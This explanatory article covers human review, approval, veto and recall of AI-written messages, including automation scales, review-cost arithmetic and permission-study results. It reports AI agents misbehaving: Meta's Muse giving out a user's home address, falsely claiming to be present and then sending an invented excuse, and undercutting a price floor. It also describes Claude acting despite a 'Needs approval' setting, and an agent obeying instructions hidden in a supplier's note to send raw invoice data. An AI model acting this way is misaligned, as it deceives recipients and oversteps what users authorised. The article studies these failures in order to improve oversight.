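# Override and recall of AI-generated messages: human review, undo and accountability

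## How an AI-generated message gets sent and who can stop it

An AI-generated message is an email, text or chat reply that a language model (software trained on very large amounts of writing to produce text) composes for a person or an organisation to send as their own. Hospitals use these tools to answer patients, and companies use them to answer customers. Since 2026, people have also let consumer AI agents haggle for them on classified-ad sites. People can control these messages through override, which is any power to edit, discard or block a message before it goes out, or recall, which is an attempt to withdraw it afterwards. Whether a recall works depends on where the message has got to and what the recipient has already done.

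Researchers study AI-generated messages as a form of AI-mediated communication. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines this as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them. The definition excludes Siri and Alexa, because they represent no other person, but includes a reply signed "Priya, Customer Care", even if Priya never saw the text. It also allows for degrees of autonomy, meaning how far the AI can work on messages without the sender's supervision. The everyday example in 2020 was Gmail's smart reply, a short ready-made answer that the sender could choose, change or ignore. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes how language models have since made it possible to generate long messages that adapt as a conversation goes on. Stanford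 HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email*, an article about the 2020 paper, forecast systems, now on sale, that would send messages with only minimal involvement from the people they wrote for.

### From request to reliance

Suppose an AI tool drafts 200 replies a day for a customer-service inbox, and 2% of the drafts contain serious errors, such as promising money the company does not owe or quoting another customer's order. One email comes from a woman who wants a refund for a kettle she bought 40 days ago, but the company accepts returns for only 30 days.

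Her email is the request that starts the tool. An employee's typed instruction could also start it, as could a standing rule, set weeks earlier, to answer every question about returns. The company can stop the message at this stage by keeping some kinds of email away from the tool. The tool then drafts a reply granting the refund, using the email, the order record and whatever policy documents it can search. Nobody outside the company has seen the draft yet, and anyone who opens it can change the sentence granting the refund or delete the draft.

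Review, if there is any, comes next. A person reads the draft and edits, discards or approves it. Release is the instruction to send, after which override is no longer possible. (Some mail programs hold a message for a few seconds after the click, which makes release slightly later.) Delivery puts a copy on a machine that the company does not control, so a recall depends on the recipient's mail system or chat platform. Once the customer has read the message, deleting it no longer helps much, because she knows what it said. Reliance is whatever she does because of the message, such as ordering a new kettle when she expects the refund, and from then on the company can apologise, explain or pay.

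The later stages can go by very quickly. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Muse is Meta's personal AI agent, a language model that runs in a loop, writing text and taking actions in the user's apps. A buyer named Usman asked whether a keyboard was still for sale. According to IT之家's *Meta AI 智能体 Muse 被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易*, a Chinese report that draws on the Guardian's account, Muse replied eagerly at once, then sent a price and Robb's home address. Some hours later Usman drove over with his wife and daughter. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the timings from a screenshot. Usman arrived around 9:15 in the evening and messaged several times. Muse sent "Yep I'm here!" at 9:27. Usman left at 9:38 and gave the seller a negative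 rating. Robb was not there, and he learned what had happened late that night.

Robb could have called off the visit in the hours after the message with the address was sent, had he known about it. He had almost no time to act on the 9:27 message, because Usman was already standing outside the building when it arrived. Usman waited another eleven minutes, and a recall feature would not have helped him much. Muse then sent an apology from Robb's account with an invented excuse that something had come up, and no person had reviewed that message either.

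### A ladder of five designs

The kettle draft and the keyboard sale differ in when the tool needs a person. Engineers worked on that problem long before software could write emails well. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels at which a person and a computer can share a decision.

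The version of the automation scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 has ten levels. At level 1, the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it acts. From level 7 up, it acts without waiting for approval or a veto. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10, it ignores the person.

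Designs for AI-written messages fit onto this scale fairly neatly:

| Design | What the tool does | If the person does nothing | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested reply | Offers a few short answers to tap | Nothing goes out | 3 |
| Editable draft | Writes one full reply for the person to change and send | Nothing goes out | 4 |
| Approval step | Prepares the message and waits for a yes | Nothing goes out | 5 |
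| Veto window | Announces the message and sends it after a set time | The message goes out | 6 |
| Sending without notice | Sends, and reports later or not at all | The message has already gone | 7 to 10 |

A suggested reply is a few words long, so a bad one is easy to spot and ignore. An editable draft may run to four paragraphs, and a wrong date in the third is easier to miss. An approval step looks much the same as a draft on screen, since both end in a click, but the person only has to approve a finished message for the tool to send, which makes it easier to approve without reading.

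A single scale hides differences between the stages of automation, which Parasuraman and colleagues proposed looking at separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The person who approves the kettle reply controls the last stage. If the screen gives her the tool's summary of the email and its reading of the returns policy, the software has already done the other three, and a mistake in any of them can look to her like established fact.

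Newer scales for AI agents classify autonomy by the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) lists five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the same five roles and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises. Neither has a separate level for the veto window. This is a weakness for messages, because the step from approval to veto changes more than any other step on the scale.

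### "Send if I say yes" and "send unless I say no"

On a screen, an approval step and a veto window may differ only in whether the button is labelled Send or Cancel. If the reviewer does nothing, the message stays unsent with an approval step but is sent when a veto window ends.

Suppose the person who reviews the 200-draft inbox steps away for an hour. Over an eight-hour day, the tool writes 25 drafts an hour. If each draft needs her approval, 25 drafts pile up and customers wait, but no wrong message is sent. If drafts are sent automatically after a ten-minute veto window, about 20 go out unread before she returns. If 2% of drafts are seriously wrong, the chance that at least one of those 20 is wrong is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about one in three. Drafts can also go out unread while she is at her desk. If she takes two minutes over each draft, she can read five within the window, so when twelve arrive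 together, the other seven go out unread.

A system that requires approval before sending also records that a person approved the message at a particular time. If the system instead sends messages unless someone objects, the record is the same whether the reviewer read the message closely or never saw it.

The veto window may still be the better choice where a late answer does more harm than a wrong one. Of the day's 200 drafts, 196 have nothing seriously wrong with them, and an approval step makes all of those customers wait for a reviewer's approval.

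Requiring approval also doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the message. Some of the evidence comes from weapons control. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, published by ICRAC, a committee that campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, cites an experiment by Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate. The guidelines attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. They also reject the veto design, arguing that a short time limit reinforces the bias and leaves no room for doubt. ICRAC has a cause to argue, and a clerk with a refund queue is under very different pressure from a missile operator, so the experiment gives no error rate for an inbox, but it does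 give reason to expect that some of the four bad drafts will be approved.

### One product, several designs

Few products require the same level of approval for every action. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that when Muse reached the UK in November 2026, it needed a separate approval for each purchase, even if the shopper had already connected the shop and saved a payment method. Robb's messages to buyers went out under a looser permission. The Czech technology site Smartmania, in *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, reports that Robb went through the records with Meta's team and found that he had chosen "Allow Always" for automatic messages on Marketplace. The messages followed a template that included the pickup address he had typed in himself. He had expected the agent to ask him again before it accepted an offer.

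Meta said that it found no breach of his privacy settings. According to a message that Muse generated for Robb, the agent had wrongly taken two separate settings, the pickup address and the automatic replies, as permission to give out the address. A language model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, but the two explanations are compatible. Robb had given permission to send messages, and a message can answer a question about a keyboard, accept a price, disclose an address or assure a stranger that somebody is at home. Robb thought the deal needed approval, but the messages that made it were going out without notice.

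Robb's trouble came mostly from a permission wider than he realised. That differs from overreach, in which an agent acts beyond what the user authorised. In one case of overreach, Muse proposed a price 100 dollars below the user's minimum, and Meta acknowledged the mistake, according to the Romanian agency Mediafax in *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*.

Other companies' products also mix designs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set any permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail freely. The same user's mailbox could therefore be under different controls depending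 on the mode. The Claude chatbot had a setting labelled "Needs approval", but it still created an email draft without asking. Such a draft does little harm because nobody has received it, but the user had chosen the strictest setting short of blocking the tool and could not turn this behaviour off.

### Sender, tool operator and provider

Whether a person or company could have changed an AI-generated message or how it was sent depends on their role. The sender is the person or organisation in whose name the message goes out. The tool operator runs the AI tool and sets what it may do. The provider builds the model or the tool.

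When a doctor answers a patient using the hospital's drafting tool, the doctor is the sender. The hospital is the tool operator and chooses which patient messages the tool drafts answers to, which records the tool can read, and whether the doctor has to open a draft before it is sent. The provider is the software company, or two companies if one built the model and another built the product around it. The doctor can override a draft, but she usually cannot change how the tool is set up or how many drafts she receives.

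When an employee answers customers with a company assistant, the reply may carry the employee's first name, but the company is the sender and the employee acts for it. The company also operates the tool, so it both makes any promise in the reply and decides how many drafts one person must read in a day.

The private user of a consumer agent has the least help. Robb was the sender, and Meta was both tool operator and provider. He could change the agent's settings but had no IT department to test them first, and Meta also wrote the permission prompt he had to interpret. In Sataua (2026), *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech compares using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list". Robb later narrowed the agent's access to his apps.

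The recipient holds none of these positions and cannot override the message. Usman believed all day that he was talking to Robb, who afterwards suggested that Meta label such messages "Sent By Muse". Senders have a reason to resist such labels. In *Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?*, Liu, Mittal and colleagues (2022) had people read twelve emails, all written by humans, and told some of them that an AI had written or helped write the emails. Those readers trusted the writers less, although the emails were the same.

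### Four wrong drafts a day

At a 2% rate of serious errors, four of the 200 daily drafts in the customer-service inbox are seriously wrong, or 1,000 over a working year of 250 days. Nobody knows in advance which four, so a reviewer has to read every draft. At two minutes each, that takes six hours and forty minutes, most of one person's day. At thirty seconds each, it takes an hour and forty minutes, but the reviewer could easily miss errors like the one in the kettle reply, which is polite and fluent and can only be caught by looking up the purchase date. Even a very good reviewer who catches nine in ten bad drafts would let about 100 through each year.

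One question is whether someone will catch those four drafts, and another is who is accountable for any that get sent. Recipients may not judge this consistently. Hancock and colleagues cite research in which readers blamed spelling mistakes on the writer, not the spellchecker, which suggests that a customer will hold the sender to whatever the message promised. But work by Hohenstein and Jung, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that when an exchange went badly, people held the human sender less responsible if AI might have been involved. Those were conversations between individuals, though, and a customer who has been promised a refund wants it from the company, whoever wrote the message. Inside the company, the blame may fall on the employee who approved the draft. If she had 199 others to get through that day and no say in the number, she may be what some writers call a moral crumple zone,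 a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

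## Choosing which messages a person must approve

A reviewer who gives two minutes to each of the 200 drafts spends nearly all of that time on the 196 with nothing seriously wrong. Some drafts tell a customer when a parcel shipped, and others promise money. The company can decide beforehand which kinds of message the tool may send without review, which a person must approve, and which the tool should never send.

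### Sorting the inbox

A company can most easily start by taking a few hundred messages it sent in the past month and grouping them by what each one does. Some give information ("Your parcel left on Tuesday"), some make promises the company may have to keep ("We'll refund the kettle"), some make accusations ("Our records show you have already claimed for this item"), and some offer condolences ("We were sorry to hear about your husband"). Many emails do more than one of these things, and the strictest rule that applies to any sentence should cover the whole message. An email with a tracking number and a $20 voucher therefore belongs with the promises.

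For each group, the sorter then writes down the worst realistic error, roughly how much harm it would do and to whom, and whether a second message could repair it. OpenAI uses some of the same tests for apps that people connect to ChatGPT. Its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes actions that may need extra review because they can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo, and the first example is sending an email or other message. These tests don't cover who would be harmed, or whether the email is a parcel update or an accusation.

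For the customer-service inbox, the result might look like this:

| Draft | Serious error | Who bears the loss | Can a second message repair it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel update | Wrong delivery day | Customer, slightly | Usually | Allow |
| Refund granted | Company owes money it never meant to pay | Company | Not once the customer has bought a replacement | Ask above a set amount |
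| Refund refused | Customer loses money she was due | Customer | Yes, if she complains | Ask |
| Reply with order details | Another customer's address | Someone outside the conversation | No | Ask |
| Suspected false claim | An honest customer accused | Customer | Partly | Ask someone who has seen the evidence |
| Condolence | May contain none | Recipient | Rarely | Never |

Software can catch some of these errors before a reviewer sees the draft. A few lines of ordinary code can compare the order number in a reply with the customer's account. They can also check the kettle's purchase date against the 30-day limit, which is the step a hurried reviewer skips. Running these checks on all 200 drafts costs almost nothing, and their accuracy doesn't decline over the day.

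### When a review pays for itself

Human review takes time, so the company needs a way to decide which drafts are worth reviewing. Let *p* be the chance that a draft contains a serious error and *L* the average loss if such a draft goes out. Let *d* be the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *c* the cost of reviewing one draft.

If nobody reviews the drafts, the company loses *pL* per draft on average. If somebody does, she misses a share 1 − *d* of the errors, so the average loss falls to *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, but the company has also paid *c*. Review is the cheaper course when

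*pL* > *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c*

which simplifies to

***p* × *d* × *L* > *c***

In the inbox, *p* is 0.02. If the reviewer costs her employer $30 an hour, the two minutes she spends on each draft cost $1, which is *c*. If she catches six errors in ten, *p* × *d* is 0.012, and review saves money when the average loss from an error is above about $83. If she catches only one in ten, *p* × *d* is 0.002, and the average loss must be above $500. Reviewing the whole inbox costs $200 a day in both cases, but she stops 2.4 of the day's four bad drafts in the first and 0.4 in the second. A company can measure *d* by planting known mistakes in her drafts and counting how many she finds.

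Suppose the kettle cost $40. Reviewing the reply that refunds it costs $1 and saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $40, or 48 cents. If only the refund is at stake, the company loses less money by skipping the review and accepting an occasional mistaken refund.

That result depends on using the same error rate for every draft, and errors are likely to cluster. Suppose three of the four bad drafts are among the day's 30 replies about refunds. In that group *p* is 10%, so reviewing a $40 refund saves $2.40 on average and costs $1. Among the other 170 drafts *p* is about 0.6%, so review pays only if an error costs more than about $280. A reviewer who reads only the 30 refund replies stops an average of 1.8 bad drafts a day for $30, compared with 2.4 for $200 for reading all 200 drafts.

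A thirty-second skim costs 25 cents, but if it catches only one error in ten, it saves money only when the average loss is above $125. At that level the careful two-minute review saves more. On these figures a skim is never the best choice, so the company should either review a draft carefully or send it without review.

### What the formula leaves out

The result depends heavily on whose losses go into *L*. Suppose the woman had bought her kettle 20 days ago and the draft wrongly refuses her refund. The company keeps $40 that it owes her, and she may decide that complaining isn't worth an afternoon. This error costs the company little and may even make it money, so a company that counts only its own losses would never review a refusal. Similarly, Usman's wasted drive to Robb's building cost Meta nothing, at least until newspapers wrote about it. The remedy is to count the customer's full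 $40 in *L*, along with the time she spends getting it back.

An average estimated from a short record can also miss rare disasters. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 serious errors cost $40 each and the other, perhaps a leaked medical detail, costs $200,000. The true average is then about $240, well above the $83 threshold. The inbox produces about 1,000 bad drafts a year, so more than one year in three would pass without the expensive error. A manager who estimated *L* from last year's complaints could easily put it at $40 and stop the reviews. For errors as large as the $200,000 one, it is safer to ask whether the company could survive one than to rely on the average.

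Besides the reviewer's wages, review has other costs: customers wait longer for replies, and reviewers sometimes make a correct reply wrong. If those effects add 50 cents to the cost of reviewing each draft, the $83 threshold rises to $125.

The formula doesn't fit messages valued for the sender's own judgment. A condolence note can be accurate, warm and correctly spelled, so a reviewer has nothing to catch and *p* is zero. But the widow who receives it takes it to mean that somebody at the company thought about her, and if nobody did, the note misleads her. The same goes for a job reference, an apology or a manager's appraisal of an employee. An approval step does little for these, because a person can approve a reference without forming any opinion of the candidate. It makes more sense for the sender to decide what she thinks before she sees a draft, though she may still use the tool for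 the wording. Someone who finds writing hard may mean every word of a letter she didn't compose, and such a letter doesn't mislead the reader.

### Asking each time, using a model, or setting a rule

There are three common ways to apply the sorting. A person can approve every message, a second AI model can check each one and stop the doubtful ones, or a person can set standing rules in advance that mark each class of message as allow, ask or never. Standing rules look best because the user decides once, calmly, and isn't interrupted afterwards.

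Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested that hope. In the study, 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry each supervised an AI assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, built around a trip. The assigned task required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Five of the 18 actions contacted other people. Three of these were required: a reply to a dinner host, a message to a roommate and a meeting invitation to a colleague. The other two, a phone call to the airport and a public post saying that the user was travelling, were overreach.

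One group of participants allowed or denied every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant. The third group first set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

| | Person approves each action | Model refers some to the person | Person sets standing rules |
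|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Decisions each person faced during the day | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who set rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than those helped by the model. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

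Most of the rules deferred the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions back to them for a decision. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. Private information is the clearest example. Every action in that category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without hindering the task, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't know what would come up that day, and "ask" must have looked like the careful answer.

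An approved overreach action isn't always a mistake, though. In all three groups, nearly everyone who was asked about the call to the airport agreed to it, and many may have wanted the flight confirmed. But even without that call, the people who had set rules approved 61% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 32% for those who were asked to approve every action. For the public post about travelling, which also tells strangers that nobody is at home, the figures were 15 out of 31 and 7 out of 34. Some people also went against their earlier answers. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule led to a participant being asked about something they had earlier said the assistant should never do, and in 24 of those cases they said yes.

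The study can't show why, but the people who set rules may have felt that they had already done the careful part. The setting was artificial, a simulation of about eleven minutes with no real money or mail at stake. Yan also added participants to the rules group alone after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar among those assigned at random. The four categories were very broad, so one rule for "send or publish" had to cover both a dinner reply and a public announcement, and 31 of 35 people chose "ask". Narrower rules might have drawn firmer answers, and Yan suggests letting the software propose them. For instance, after someone approves several messages to the same recipient, it could offer an "allow" rule for that recipient and keep asking about strangers.

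A useful inbox rule would name things that software can check, such as a parcel update containing no sum of money, or a refund under $50 within 30 days. A vaguer rule depends on software to recognise what the rule covers, which it may fail to do. Yan also built a classifier that used a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories, and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The simulated rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. An "allow" rule can instead permit too much, as Robb discovered when he chose "Allow Always" and the agent gave out his address.

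The model in Yan's second group sorted well. It referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with three actions that the task required, and allowed the three ordinary messages. The participants approved 46% of the overreach actions. The model could only allow an action or refer it, so the final decision on the referred actions was left to people who were inclined to approve them.

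Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approval with a model that can block actions itself. In a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's programming agent, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the model blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If an inbox reviewer's catch rate fell in the same way, the average loss at which review pays for itself would rise from $294 to $1,000 during the day, which is a good reason to send her fewer drafts.

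Anthropic was testing its own product to justify a new default, and a command that wipes a database is not much like an email. The model check in Claude Code targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. A polite reply granting a refund ten days after the deadline is unlikely to look like any of these, and a model without access to the returns policy can't detect the mistake. More encouragingly, Anthropic also found that users refused only 3% of the agent's individual requests but rejected 39% of its plans. People do push back when they have something substantial to judge, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

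Model review is cheap enough to use alongside a person. Suppose a check costs one cent a draft and catches three errors in ten. It pays for itself when the average loss from an error is above $1.67, as it is for nearly all the mail. The drafts that pass have an error rate of 1.4%, so the careful reviewer's threshold rises from $83 to $119 and she can skip more low-stakes mail. But if the model catches the obvious errors and leaves her the subtle ones, her catch rate will also fall.

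### What Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT do by default

Most people will never sort their messages this way, so a product's default settings largely determine which messages get reviewed. These defaults can change within weeks.

In August 2026, Claude became able to send email through its Gmail connector, which links the chatbot to a user's mailbox. Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* reported that users on paid plans could choose whether Claude needed their approval, and that it asked by default. In October, Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors* still listed approval as the default for sending, replying and forwarding. Later that month, Anthropic began making Auto mode the default for new sessions in most of its apps. In this mode, an automated check replaces most requests for approval. By late November, the page described approval as the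 default only "outside Auto mode" and warned that the check can miss risky actions.

A setting called "Needs approval" no longer guarantees that Claude will ask before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a guide to Claude's mode for longer tasks, an action with that label runs without a question in Auto mode unless the mode's check flags it. An action set to "Always allow" usually skips the check too. In early summer, Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft without asking under "Needs approval", and the chatbot said it had inferred permission from their request. Anthropic has now documented this kind of exception, which also covers sending messages. The guide also advises users to stay close to work with real consequences, such as "messages sent as you".

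A private user can switch to Manual mode, which restores approval requests, or set the sending tool to "Always ask", an option that Anthropic is introducing gradually. That setting applies in every mode, but clicking "Always allow" in a chat later overrides it. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owners have final control. They can set an action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for everyone, so a company can let Claude read and summarise mail but not send any. They also decide whether members may skip approval. Auto mode is becoming the default on Team plans, while Enterprise plans mostly start in Manual.

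Google still relies on its agent Gemini Spark asking the user first. The August 2026 version of *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* says the agent is "designed to ask" for confirmation before it sends communications, but Google doesn't guarantee that it always will. Google warns that if a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action. Confirmation can also become a formality. *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, which covers a related tool for personal accounts, describes a "Confirm all" button next to the separate ones, so a user could approve several emails with one tap. Users can turn Spark off, and administrators in organisations can switch off Gemini's access to Workspace apps such as Gmail, for everyone or for particular departments.

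ChatGPT's default is less clear. When iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT’s new send email feature* tested sending through Gmail in June 2026, ChatGPT showed the full message for approval the first time. By late November, OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* listed four levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions and, for some apps, allow everything. The third is the default unless another setting overrides it. It lets low-risk actions run without asking, while sensitive ones may need approval or be refused. OpenAI includes sending an email among the actions that may need review, so a user can usually expect to be asked, but the software decides each time.

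Users have less control over approvals in company accounts. On eligible personal accounts, ChatGPT may offer an "Always allow" button when it asks for approval, but OpenAI doesn't offer it to members of managed workspaces for these actions. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators choose the workspace's default approval level, can set a different level for a particular app, and can turn off actions that change anything in many apps. Those levels apply only to ordinary conversations. For Workspace Agents, which employees build for their colleagues to use, the builder decides when the agent asks for approval. If a company uses one to handle its inbox, the builder could decide whether refunds need approval, and may never have answered a customer's email.

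## Designing the screen where a person edits, discards or approves a draft

If the approval screen for refund replies shows only the kettle reply and a Send button, a reviewer can read the reply carefully and still wrongly approve it, because the purchase date needed to check it is in the order record.

### What the reviewer sees

Approval prompts often name the next step but don't explain what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents working on people's files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed the user a command to approve but didn't explain how it would affect the files. Approving "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. An email tool that asks "Send reply to order 4471?" likewise names the step without explaining its effect. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking because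 the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session.

The screen should show the message exactly as the customer will receive it, including any older emails quoted underneath, which may contain internal notes. It should show full email addresses, because a display name such as "Accounts" could belong to anyone, and let the reviewer open attachments without leaving the screen. The customer's email and the relevant company rule should appear in their original words, not in the tool's summary.

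Patient photographs appear to help hospital staff notice when they are entering an order for the wrong patient. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers 2,558,746 orders placed for 71,851 patients. Staff entered significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when a photograph appeared at the top of the record, and it took them no extra time. In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that photographs were associated with 40% lower odds of staff withdrawing an order and entering it again, a common sign of a wrong-patient order. Both studies were observational, so patients without photographs may have differed in other ways, such as arriving in a rush. In an inbox, a picture of the product might serve the same purpose, since a reviewer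 who sees a toaster beside a reply about a kettle will probably stop before approving it.

The screen also has to help her check the draft's factual claims. The model could explain why it granted the refund, or the screen could link to the order record and the returns policy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches by giving 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented model. The study varied whether each answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. Models can also supply bad sources, so it is safer for ordinary software to attach the links, using the order number.

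### Sending, discarding and changing a draft

People tend to take whichever option is easiest. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece while an AI tool suggested text whenever they paused. One described the suggestions as "more like a default". Another read the first few in full, came to trust them, and then started pressing Tab to accept suggestions without reading to the end. An approval screen encourages the same habit if Send is a large coloured button that the Enter key also triggers, while Discard is hidden in a menu. The buttons can just as easily be the same size, with none selected in advance.

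The work that follows a discard also affects the reviewer's decision. Suppose she has to write a reply herself whenever she discards a draft, which takes five minutes. Replacing the day's four bad drafts would take only 20 minutes, a small loss to the company. But with 60 drafts waiting, she can send each one with a click or spend five minutes replacing it, which gives her a reason to send drafts she doubts. Requiring her to explain each discard strengthens that incentive, unless sending requires a reason too. The screen should let her discard a draft with one click, then either start a blank reply or pass the email to a colleague.

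According to Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026), users can revise a draft by typing an instruction, such as adding a deadline, and can undo or redo the change. Before that, Gmail offered only preset revisions such as Polish, Formalize and Shorten, which don't change the substance of a message, such as whether it grants or refuses a refund. A model asked to rewrite one sentence may also alter others, so the screen should mark every difference from the version the reviewer last read.

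A draft can also change after the reviewer approves it. A colleague might correct the amount, or the tool might add a recipient. Her approval should cover one exact text, one list of recipients and one set of attachments, and it should lapse if any of them changes. Software can enforce this by computing a short code from the whole message when she approves it and again just before sending. If the codes differ, the message goes back to her. Her approval should also lapse if the customer writes again while the reply is waiting for its scheduled time, even though the draft hasn't changed.

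### Four approval screens compared

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of these ideas. It examines actions that look harmless alone. In its example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a normal approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

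The researchers built a screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, following four design principles:

1. Restate the user's original instruction word for word.
2. Show the exact action that will run, as recorded by software that never relies on the agent's own account, and check again if its details change after review.
3. Put the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps into one statement.
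4. Link each claim to the events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

In the invoice example, the reviewer reads above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to check it against the instruction.

Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens, 20 per screen. Each person approved or denied 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. The conventional screen gave a short description of the action. A second version added exact details such as the file and recipient. The log version also showed the original instruction and every earlier event in time order. The ledger showed the same facts as the log, arranged according to the four principles.

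| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points from the conventional screen to the log, and by another 8.3 with the ledger, which presented the same facts in a different arrangement. After adjusting for the type of task and other factors, the estimated difference between the ledger and the log was 7.9 points. Given the model and data, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals with the ledger and 3.8 points more, so the ledger may be no better than the log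 at preventing them. It was probably about five seconds faster per decision. Neither screen did well when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

The ledger also made people slightly more suspicious of legitimate requests, which matters in an inbox where nearly all the drafts are good. Suppose the study's rates held for the 200 drafts. Compared with the conventional screen, the ledger would stop about 1.2 more of the day's four bad drafts, hold up about 11 more of the 196 good ones, and take 56 more minutes. A needless hold does less harm than a refusal did in the study, because an inbox reviewer can correct a draft she doubts. However, half of the study's requests were unsafe, compared with 2% of these drafts, and Hossain and colleagues expect that when violations are rare, the main danger is that reviewers get used to approving.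 The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis.

In a separate test without people, the software behind the ledger raised an alert at 107 of 120 points where an agent was about to break its instructions. When it could also block actions, the harmful runs that went through fell from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. With blocking on, each agent finished four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Blocking what software can recognise prevented more harm than any of the four screens did, but the kinds of harm differ, since software that can trace where a file came from can't judge whether a grieving customer deserves an exception to the returns policy.

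### Making the reviewer stop and think

Even a good screen doesn't help if the reviewer approves drafts without thinking about them. To prevent this, designers borrow a technique from medicine called a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person think before continuing. Examples in medicine include checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

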